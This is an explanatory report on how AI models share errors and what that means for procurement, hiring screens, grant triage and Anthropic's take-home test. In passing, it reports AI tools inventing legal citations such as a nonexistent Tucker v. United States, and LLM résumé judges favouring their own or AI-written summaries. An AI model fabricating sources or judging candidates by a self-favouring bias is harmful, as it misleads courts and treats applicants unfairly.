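How much risk applicants share depends partly on how often AI models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions, one with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions and the other with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Counting only these questions keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

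On the first leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting and people would often choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

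Models agreed on more wrong answers if they were more accurate, came from the same company, had the same basic design or were of similar size. On the first leaderboard, two models from one company agreed only 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the second leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points, a shared design 8 and higher accuracy 5. A firm that switches from one leading chatbot to another may therefore still share more of its rivals' mistakes than it expects.

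Two models can also be nearly identical without users knowing. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Higher accuracy still reduces the number of mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two effects. If two models each fail with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ (rho), both fail with probability

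p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two weak models each fail 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, and two strong ones each fail 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6. The weak models fail together 8.8% of the time and the strong ones only 3.1%, so a buyer is better off with the strong ones. But when one weak model fails, the other also fails 44% of the time, compared with 62% for the strong ones. With better models like these, a buyer would need a backup less often, but the backup would also be less likely to work when needed.

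Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on judging whether statements were true. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these pairs accepted a false statement 8.9% of the time, only slightly less often than in pairs from one family (9.8%). With another method of reading the judgements, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from different families, as the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs.

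### When every model is wrong

Pairwise failure rates can understate the risk to a funder with many projects. Suppose each of three projects fails 10% of the time, and any two of them fail together 4% of the time. With these same rates, the funder could lose everything 4% of the time, if every joint failure involves all three projects, or never, if every joint failure involves exactly two.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, which is more than twice the 2.3% implied by the correlations between pairs of models. On a set of programming tasks, all the models tested failed together 7.9% of the time. With only 17 such maths problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as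 a failure by every model. Even so, there seem to be some problems that all the models fail on.

Most models can also be wrong when one or two are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An evaluator who trusts a claim because most bids make it would run the same risk, particularly if only one firm got the law right.

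How much different models' errors overlap varies a lot between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But on the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was only 0.12, while the average within a group of other models was 0.90. A firm that changes chatbots might therefore avoid most of its rivals' mistakes on one kind of work but few of them on another.

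Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They estimated how differently two models write by compressing their answers together, because texts that share patterns compress into less space. Models that differed more on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the link was modest. Once they held this measure fixed, models whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer mistakes, so a buyer can't judge whether two models will fail together just by checking whether they express different ideas. Groups of five models chosen for their different ways of writing gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

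### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Exam answers are very different from business plans or research projects. Programs are a closer test, because a client who holds a software competition receives the programs themselves and can run them all on the same inputs. Engineers have studied separately written programs since before AI could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The method works best if the teams' mistakes are unrelated.

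Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before it was tested on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives as the number expected if failures were unrelated.

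About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and some were shared by programs from different universities. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people get the same parts of a problem wrong because those parts are harder. Winners can therefore fail together without any AI, and the question for this report is whether a shared model makes that more likely.

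In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, which can write, run and correct code. They used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the trial cases, and 27 of those programs never failed in the main test. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, against 115 expected.

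That looks like less overlap than among the students, but one very bad program inflates the expected number. The 13 programs in Pascal, the language the students used, had 419 joint failures against about 3 expected. The two experiments don't settle whether AI agents share more faults than people do, partly because the agents were much more reliable than the students.

Many of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they lie almost in a line. Agents from several companies made this mistake, so changing supplier would not reliably have avoided it.

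Combining several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three, with each group deciding by majority vote. The groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which two better programs could outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members had the same fault. Likewise, hiring several suppliers would protect the council from one firm's incompetence but not from a misconception that most of them share.

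In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs from the same model with programs from different models. They used twelve models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three kinds of prompt, and excluded programs that failed basic tests. On an average problem, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain.

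A majority vote among three programs from at least two models added 44% of the reliability it would have added if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from one model, it added 27%. With five programs, the figures were 44% for at least two models and 24% for one. Sharing a model therefore made programs fail together more often, but programs from different models also tended to fail together.

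Varying the prompt hardly helped. Groups of three programs achieved 41% of the gain when all three came from the same kind of prompt and 44% when the prompts differed, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that some had the same underlying fault even though they failed on different inputs. Two bids could likewise share a bad assumption and go wrong in different ways.

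Contrary to Kim and colleagues' results, the stronger models' failures in this study tended to have less in common with those of other models. Weaker models may share simple errors, such as using a method that is too slow, that stronger ones avoid. None of the twelve models was among the most advanced available, so the result may not apply to those. Combining two different models didn't improve on the best single model, since even the best pair was slightly less reliable.

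### Invented citations in procurement disputes

The best-documented AI errors in public procurement come from legal disputes about contracts. *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation*, a review by the American law firm Burr & Forman, identifies at least twenty public decisions by US tribunals in 2025 that showed signs of AI misuse, mainly invented legal citations. The decisions covered 31 filings, mostly at the Government Accountability Office, which hears firms' complaints about how agencies award contracts. In 19 of the 20 decisions, the party at fault had no lawyer.

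These filings were complaints and appeals, not bids, and competition winners wrote few of them. The errors were also similar but not identical. One firm might cite a decision that doesn't exist while another misstates what a real decision held. Five of the twenty decisions on the law firm's list concern a single company, Oready, so one careless user accounts for part of the total. Tribunals can easily discover that a case doesn't exist, but they are less likely to notice if several firms rely on the same plausible but mistaken reading of a real one.

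Two people in separate cases before the Court of Federal Claims seem to have run into the same AI error, since both cited a nonexistent case called Tucker v. United States. The court suggested that both AI programs may have made up the name from the Tucker Act, the law that gives the court its jurisdiction. A request for a precedent in that court would probably mention the act or lead the model to it, so two users could easily get the same made-up case. Alternatively, one of them may have copied the other, or both may have used the same document. The two weren't competing for anything, so the shared error didn't deprive a buyer of a backup.

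### No known case of winners failing together

Nobody seems to have published a case in which several winners of a real competition failed together because they had used the same AI model. Pappalardo found unsupported claims in AI-rewritten résumés in a simulation, but didn't test whether different applicants' résumés contained the same ones. Real hiring records do show overlap in evaluators' rejections. *Algorithmic Monoculture*, by elmerdata, reports that one vendor's screening tools rejected some people for all ten jobs they applied for.

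The lack of a known case is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Projects that started since 2023 may not have had time to fail, and buyers seldom know which model a supplier used. A council also never finds out whether the runner-up would have failed.

Contracts that a buyer splits between two or more suppliers would be a good place to look for shared failures. Suppose 200 contracts each have two suppliers, and each supplier fails 10% of the time. Both suppliers should fail in about 2 contracts if failures are independent, and in about 10 or 11 if half of the risk is shared. A few hundred contracts could therefore reveal a large effect.

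The researcher would still have to show that AI was the cause. A sudden rise in the minimum wage or a badly written contract can ruin both suppliers even if neither used AI. The researcher would need to compare pairs of suppliers that used the same model, different models and no model, all doing similar work. They would also need the full bids and the buyer's records of what went wrong, to check whether the failure followed from a mistake in both bids. In the cleaning example, this would mean finding the same out-of-date wage figure in both bids and showing that it caused both firms to run out of money.

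A client who commissions the same program from three suppliers could find shared failures sooner by running all three on the same inputs, as Ron and colleagues did, and asking the suppliers which models they used.

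## Evidence on evaluators that share a model

Employers who screen applicants with the same algorithm can also make the same mistakes, so they may all reject the same good applicant. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the employers can be worse off too, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the reviewers it replaces.

### Two firms and one algorithm

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, but neither can see how good the applicants are. Each firm can rank them using its own reviewers, whose errors are unrelated to those of the other firm's reviewers, or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

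Suppose one candidate in the pool is worth 100 to the firm that hires her, and everyone else is worth 0. A firm's own reviewers identify her half the time and otherwise rank her too low to be hired. The algorithm identifies her 70% of the time. The table shows a firm's expected gain.

| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 37.5 | 32.5 |
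| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5 | 35 |

If both firms use their own reviewers, at least one firm spots the star 75% of the time, and each is equally likely to get her, so each expects 37.5. If both use the algorithm, they reach the same verdict on her, so she gets a job only 70% of the time and each firm expects 35.

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. It gets 52.5 instead of 37.5 if the rival uses its own reviewers, and 35 instead of 32.5 if the rival uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore use it and get 35 each, less than the 37.5 they would get if it didn't exist, and neither gains by going back to its own reviewers alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

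In this example, if the algorithm spots the star candidate between about 67% and 75% of the time, both firms use it even though both would do better if neither did. Above 75%, it is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. Between 50% and 67%, only one firm uses the algorithm, because the other does better with its own reviewers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms will both choose, even though their combined hires would be better if both used human reviewers. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is better on average than the second person on that list. The firm that hires second therefore benefits from using an independent ranking instead of sharing its rival's. The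 second condition is that this firm does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good applicant behind.

Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors evaluators make. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett–Luce model, which is also standard, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking. In some cases, a firm even does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

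The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. With three applicants and one common type of error, the firms together lose about 4%. In an example with three firms, each gets 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct worse cases, including some in which bad hires turn an overall gain into a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

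### Which applicants gain

A model with only two firms can't show what happens to an applicant who applies widely. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms that all want the same people. Each firm estimates every applicant's ability with some error and makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff. Applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs settle at the level that exactly fills the jobs.

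The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, in which 1,000 people each apply to all 25 firms, which have 500 jobs in total. Ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors from −0.5 to 0.5. Firms either share one score for each applicant or score applicants separately.

| Applicant's ability | Gets a job, shared score | Gets a job, separate scores | Gets first choice, shared score | Gets first choice, separate scores |
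|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 90% of the pool | 90% | 100% | 90% | 44% |
| Better than 60% | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| Better than 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Better than 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

When employers share a score, weaker applicants benefit most. One lucky score counts with every employer, so some of them get jobs that would otherwise have gone to stronger applicants. Stronger applicants face a trade-off. Someone better than 90% of the pool is about twice as likely to get her first choice, but now has a one-in-ten chance of getting no job.

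The firms fill 500 jobs whether or not they share a score, so sharing changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. The average ability of the people hired is 0.67 with a shared score and 0.75 with separate scores, which is almost exactly the best possible.

Separate scores work so well because an applicant needs only one offer, so her best score out of 25 determines whether she gets a job. Nearly everyone gets at least one very lucky score, so luck differs little between applicants and hiring depends mostly on ability. This holds only if very large errors are rare enough. If they are common, the best of many scores is still largely luck.

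The advantage of separate scores also depends on candidates applying to similar numbers of firms. With separate scores, a candidate better than 60% of the pool would have a 98% chance of a job if she applied to all 25 firms, as everyone else did, but a 14% chance if she applied to only one. With a shared score, her chance would be 60% either way. Peng and Garg note that Americans who applied to 15 or more colleges in 2021–22 through the Common App, a shared application form, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

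Real evaluators are never as independent as those in the model. Recruiters at different firms may favor candidates from the same universities, and Kim and colleagues found that AI models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Most real markets therefore fall between the two cases in the table.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the relevant role from those of random players. Employers usually rejected the applicants the model didn't recommend.

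The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The models rejected about 42% of applications.

The researchers first looked for adverse impact, a term in US employment law. A position has adverse impact on a group if the group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's rate and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all applications combined, no group's pass rate was below the four-fifths threshold. Black applicants passed 52.5% of the time and white applicants 58.3%, a ratio of 0.90.

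Pooling the positions hid larger gaps within some of them. About 11% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.87% of the applications Black applicants submitted. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% of positions and 14.74% of applications. These are probably underestimates, because most applicants didn't report their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did. A single employer's own algorithm could also have adverse impact, so these figures don't show how much sharing a vendor adds.

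The better evidence on sharing a model comes from people who applied for several jobs. Of those who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the share would have been about one in 6,000. Of those who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, against about 3% by the same calculation. The researchers used a more careful baseline, which allows for some positions rejecting more people than others. For every number of applications, people were still rejected from all their positions more often than expected by chance.

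Some positions used the same model, but very few people applied to different employers that shared one. Different models still used largely the same games. Because pymetrics kept a person's results for 330 days, one bad session could count against an applicant for nearly a year.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers. The rejections matched what independent decisions would produce, which suggests that the pattern at pymetrics came from the shared vendor. But Kline's team designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so none was weak enough to deserve rejection everywhere. Because real applicants vary in strength, good evaluators working separately would also reject many of the same people. In the last table, everyone in the bottom 40% was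 shut out even when evaluators scored separately.

The 4% could therefore include people whom the games misjudged, people unsuited to all ten jobs, or both. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability that could tell these groups apart.

They could test whether applying more widely would have helped, because software can score the same person for any job. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. The researchers then simulated people applying only to jobs similar to those they had chosen. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models made independent decisions. Extra applications still helped, unlike in Peng and Garg's extreme case of a single shared score.

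### AI judges and AI-written résumés

The pymetrics applicants played games, so a chatbot couldn't write their entries. If applicants write with a language model and employers screen with one, both may use the same model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether this gives some applicants an advantage.

One study used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chatbots were common. The researchers removed each résumé's opening summary and had several models write a new one from the rest of the text. They then showed each model the original summary and its own version, and asked it to choose the stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so the candidate's ability gave the model no reason to prefer either one.

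The researchers measure bias as the chance that a model picks its own version minus the chance that it picks the other one. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the five larger models had biases of 67% to 82%, which means they picked their own version about 84% to 91% of the time. The smallest model tested showed no bias. In a separate check on three of the larger models, each favoured its own summary even when human judges thought the original was better.

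"Self-preference" may be a misleading name for much of this effect, because models favoured their own writing much less when the alternative came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 had no strong preference. When the researchers used human judgements to adjust for quality, none of these three models reliably favoured its own summaries over the others'. A general preference for the way AI models write would explain most of these results.

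Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. They had a model choose four candidates to interview from ten résumés, five with human-written summaries and five with the model's own summaries for the same people. The résumés with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The bias therefore still matters when a model ranks a whole pool, but the two groups in this pool did not differ in ability. In a real pool, a large difference in experience might outweigh a well-written summary.

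In a revised version of the paper, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with summaries that models had only polished, which is closer to what many applicants do. The bias was generally smaller, but most models still preferred the version they had polished.

The study also tested two remedies for the bias. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut Llama 3.3's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Combining each of the three larger models with two small ones and taking a majority vote cut the bias to between 23% and 30%. Lower bias doesn't guarantee better choices, though. Adding two judges who picked at random would also reduce the bias, but it would make the panel worse at spotting a strong applicant.

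The advantage of writing with the employer's model would disappear if every applicant did it, as with other writing help. Until then, applicants have a reason to find out which model an employer uses and write with it. Raghavan's theory predicts that rivals will spread out over different tools when similarity hurts them, but an evaluator that favors its own model's writing gives them a reason to use the same one.

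All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias may be different today.

### AI scores for grant applications

A funder that uses AI to screen proposals also needs to know how well the scores match expert judgement. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* tested this on 2,267 applications to two British research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical sciences. To protect applicants' confidentiality, the researchers used six open models that could run inside a secure system without internet access.

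The best of them was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google. It scored each application ten times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the results. The averages had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. Their correlation with a single reviewer's score was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between two human reviewers.

When reviewers gave one application a higher average score than another, the model's scores would also rank it higher 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model might have done better if it had seen each whole application, as the reviewers did, instead of only two sections.

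The model matched the funding panel less well. Its average correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. Panel members probably agree with each other partly because they see the reviewers' scores before giving their own.

These correlations allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a funder let such a model reject half its applications. If scores follow a bell curve and the average of three reviewers' scores is correct, the model would reject about 32% of the proposals in the true top tenth. A single human reviewer would reject about 26%, and a coin toss 50%. The model is therefore not much worse than one reviewer, but neither is accurate enough to reject half the field alone. The Spanish funder la Caixa uses language models to pick out weak proposals, but has people quickly check those proposals before rejecting any.

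Using several models may not add much independent judgement. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström (2026) had models score Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. On average, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.34 with each other but only 0.22 with the experts' average score. This suggests that the models share some way of judging that the experts don't, although unreliable expert scores would also lower the correlation between models and experts.

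Geraint Rees, co-author of the study of rising application numbers, worries about AI agents both writing and reviewing proposals. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, he says that these agents have all learned from the same work. Over time, he expects the system to measure "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded."

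Qian and colleagues found that proposals with more AI involvement were closer to the previous year's awards. At NIH, these proposals were also more likely to win, even though the reviewers were human. An AI reviewer that learned what a good proposal looks like from the same awards might favor such proposals even more. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing AI and human reviewers on the same mix of safe and unusual projects.

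### A funding call that AI cut in half

In 2026, CRANE, a British cyber security research network, let AI reject proposals without a human check. The network is led by Oxford University's computer science department and has £6 million in public funding, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. The money comes from UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, and CRANE gives some of it to other researchers as grants for pilot projects.

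On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI "triage" tool had rejected half the proposals in CRANE's latest call before any person had read them. Academics objected, and ten days later the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the review of all the applications. In slides for applicants that June, CRANE (2026) had suggested "avoiding automation bias and maintaining human control" as a research topic, where automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

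If CRANE's tool was about as accurate as Gemma 3 27B, it would have rejected roughly a third of the best proposals. The tool could have been more or less accurate than that, since a call for small cyber security projects is quite different from the general calls in the test. UKRI's own plans are more cautious. In September 2026, it said it would test an initial triage of applications in which its staff would do the sorting.

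The second review could show how accurate the tool was. If the new reviewers don't know which proposals it rejected, CRANE can compare their scores for the two halves and count how many winners came from the rejected half. A tool that picked at random would have rejected about half of the winners.

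## Redesigning the test so that it still separates applicants

Evaluators can also change what they ask applicants to do. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes in detail how the AI company Anthropic has tried this. Hume helps lead the team that makes Anthropic's models run fast on specialised chips, and he wrote the team's hiring test. He has had to replace the test twice because Anthropic's own model, Claude, kept catching up with the applicants.

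### Anthropic's take-home test

In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train a new model on far more hardware than before, and had more promising applicants than its staff could interview. Hume spent two weeks writing a four-hour take-home test. Applicants had to rewrite a slow program for a simulated chip so that it finished in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip could do many things at once, but the program did them one at a time, so applicants could speed it up in many separate ways. Hume wanted a task with so much room for improvement that even strong applicants wouldn't finish it.

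Applicants could use AI, as they would at work. He expected a long task to be too hard for AI to do alone, so applicants would still have to show their own skill.

About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. One applicant in the first group scored far above everyone else. Soon after he started work, he worked around a software bug that was delaying a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little on their résumés to recommend them.

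By May 2025, more than half the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them in the same four hours, but the test could still identify the strongest, because a better model hides the differences between weaker applicants first. Suppose five applicants would score 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 on their own, and any of them can submit the AI's solution instead. If the AI scores 50, the scores become 50, 50, 60, 75 and 90, and the employer can still rank the top three. If the AI scores 90, all five get 90.

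For the second version, Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and made applicants start there. He also cut the time to two hours, because finding four free hours was delaying applications by weeks. This version lasted several months.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the test's pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped, convinced, as most people are, that the chip's memory was too slow to allow further gains. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick needed to get there. After two hours, it had matched the best result anyone had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

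Hume considered asking applicants to do much better than Claude could alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Claude would be far ahead by then, so an applicant's best strategy might be to watch it work.

His next attempt used a hard problem from his own work, rearranging a grid of data without causing clashes in the chip's memory. Claude found a shortcut he had missed. He blocked the shortcut, and Claude seemed stuck until he gave it longer to think, and then it solved the problem. He concluded that the problem was a poor choice, because engineers have struggled with it on many kinds of chip and Claude had probably learned from what they wrote.

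So Hume looked for problems that few people have written about. The third version consists of puzzles inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. Applicants must solve each one in a tiny, awkward instruction set, using as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools and must decide whether to build their own. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he tried on it, and his colleagues could still outperform it on the others. Hume regrets losing the realism of the first test, which worked "because it resembled real work."

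### What one employer's report can show

The evidence that Claude beat the test is strong because the score is an objective count and Anthropic has published the original problem for anyone to try. Dmytro's *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took about half an hour and about $3 to match Claude Opus 4's best result. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists results from newer models, and documentation on Mintlify gives the starting point.

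| Solution to the original problem | Time taken | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | | 147,734 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 30 minutes | 2,160 |
| Best person within the time limit | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

The two newest results are single runs, and Paradigm warns that repeat runs may give different numbers. In January 2026, the best person with unlimited time was still well ahead of Claude. Hume didn't give that person's cycle count, so it's unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten it.

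The evidence that the test finds good engineers is much weaker. Hume describes a few successful hires but gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and Anthropic never sees how the people it rejected would have done. He reports that scores on the third version match the quality of applicants' past work well. This is encouraging, but employers can already see past work, so a test adds most when its scores differ from what that work suggests, as they did for the graduates with little on their résumés.

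Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the third version. At the end of October 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) still described it as the test that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve, although Anthropic had released several stronger models by then.

Results from other puzzles suggest that unfamiliarity protects a test for months rather than years. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room game built in April 2026 as a private test of AI models. Opus 5 became the first to solve it only a few months later. *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (Migdał and Grabowski) reports that two leading models could solve almost every level they tried of a game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. The models took much longer than people, so a tight time limit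 might keep some puzzles useful for longer. But this game is well known and its solutions are online, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar puzzles.

Rieseberg (2026), another Anthropic manager, writes in *Hunger beats tenure* that he stopped giving applicants coding interviews in October 2026. He used to find them a "weak but useful predictor", but now thinks his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests. Hume wanted to see an applicant's own skill behind the AI's work, whereas Rieseberg thinks even a perfectly supervised coding interview would measure the wrong skill. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiring managers across the company now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise.

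Rieseberg hasn't settled on a replacement. According to TechSpot, he looks through portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and principled thinking. AI can also build prototypes, so he may soon face Hume's problem.

### How well other methods predict performance

Psychologists have long measured how well a hiring method works by its validity, the correlation between people's scores on it and their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. Validity is the r in the selection-gain formula, with job performance in place of ability.

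*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed decades of such studies and concluded that most earlier estimates were 0.10 to 0.20 too high because researchers had overcorrected for the applicants who weren't hired. If an employer hires only high scorers, their scores are bunched together, which hides part of the link with performance, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. But many studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Their scores are nearly as spread out as those of applicants, so the correlation needs little adjustment.

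The table gives the revised figures for some common methods. The third column gives the validity that each method exceeds in nine out of ten settings. The fourth gives the result of the selection-gain formula, in standard deviations of job performance. The last gives the gap between the average scores of White and Black people in the United States, also in standard deviations.

| Method | Average validity | Exceeded in 90% of settings | Gain from picking the best of ten | Black–White gap |
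|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Scored questionnaire about the past | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

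In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, and interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job. In a scored questionnaire, each answer earns points according to how well earlier employees who gave it performed.

Even the best selection method predicts job performance only roughly. If two applicants take a structured interview, the one who scores higher will be the better worker about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for an unstructured interview. Validity also varies widely between employers, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up by the same research team, recommends that employers consider this variation as well as the average.

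These figures predate chatbots. They should still hold for in-person interviews, but they are weak evidence about work samples that applicants complete at home with AI. They may also be wrong for jobs that AI has changed as much as Rieseberg describes. Because they describe individual workers, they don't measure how well an interview with a cleaning firm's managers would predict how clean the schools would be.

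According to Hough and Oswald's *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, one conclusion from the revision is that methods tailored to a particular job generally predict better. Hume gave up some of that tailoring when he switched to puzzles, which may now work more like a test of cognitive ability. On average, though, ability tests have almost the same validity as work samples, so he may not have lost much accuracy. The larger racial gap in ability test scores is a better reason for concern.

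With gaps of this size, if an employer set a pass mark that half of White applicants reached, about 41% of Black applicants would pass a structured interview, but only about 25% would pass a work sample. The four-fifths threshold for adverse impact would be 40%, so the interview pass rate would be just above it and the work sample pass rate far below. A higher pass mark would widen the relative gap with either method.

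### The price of seeing applicants in person

Hume wrote a take-home test because live interviews took too much staff time. Having two people interview each of 1,000 applicants for an hour would take 2,000 staff hours, more than a year of one person's work. Most employers therefore interview only a shortlist, usually chosen from written applications.

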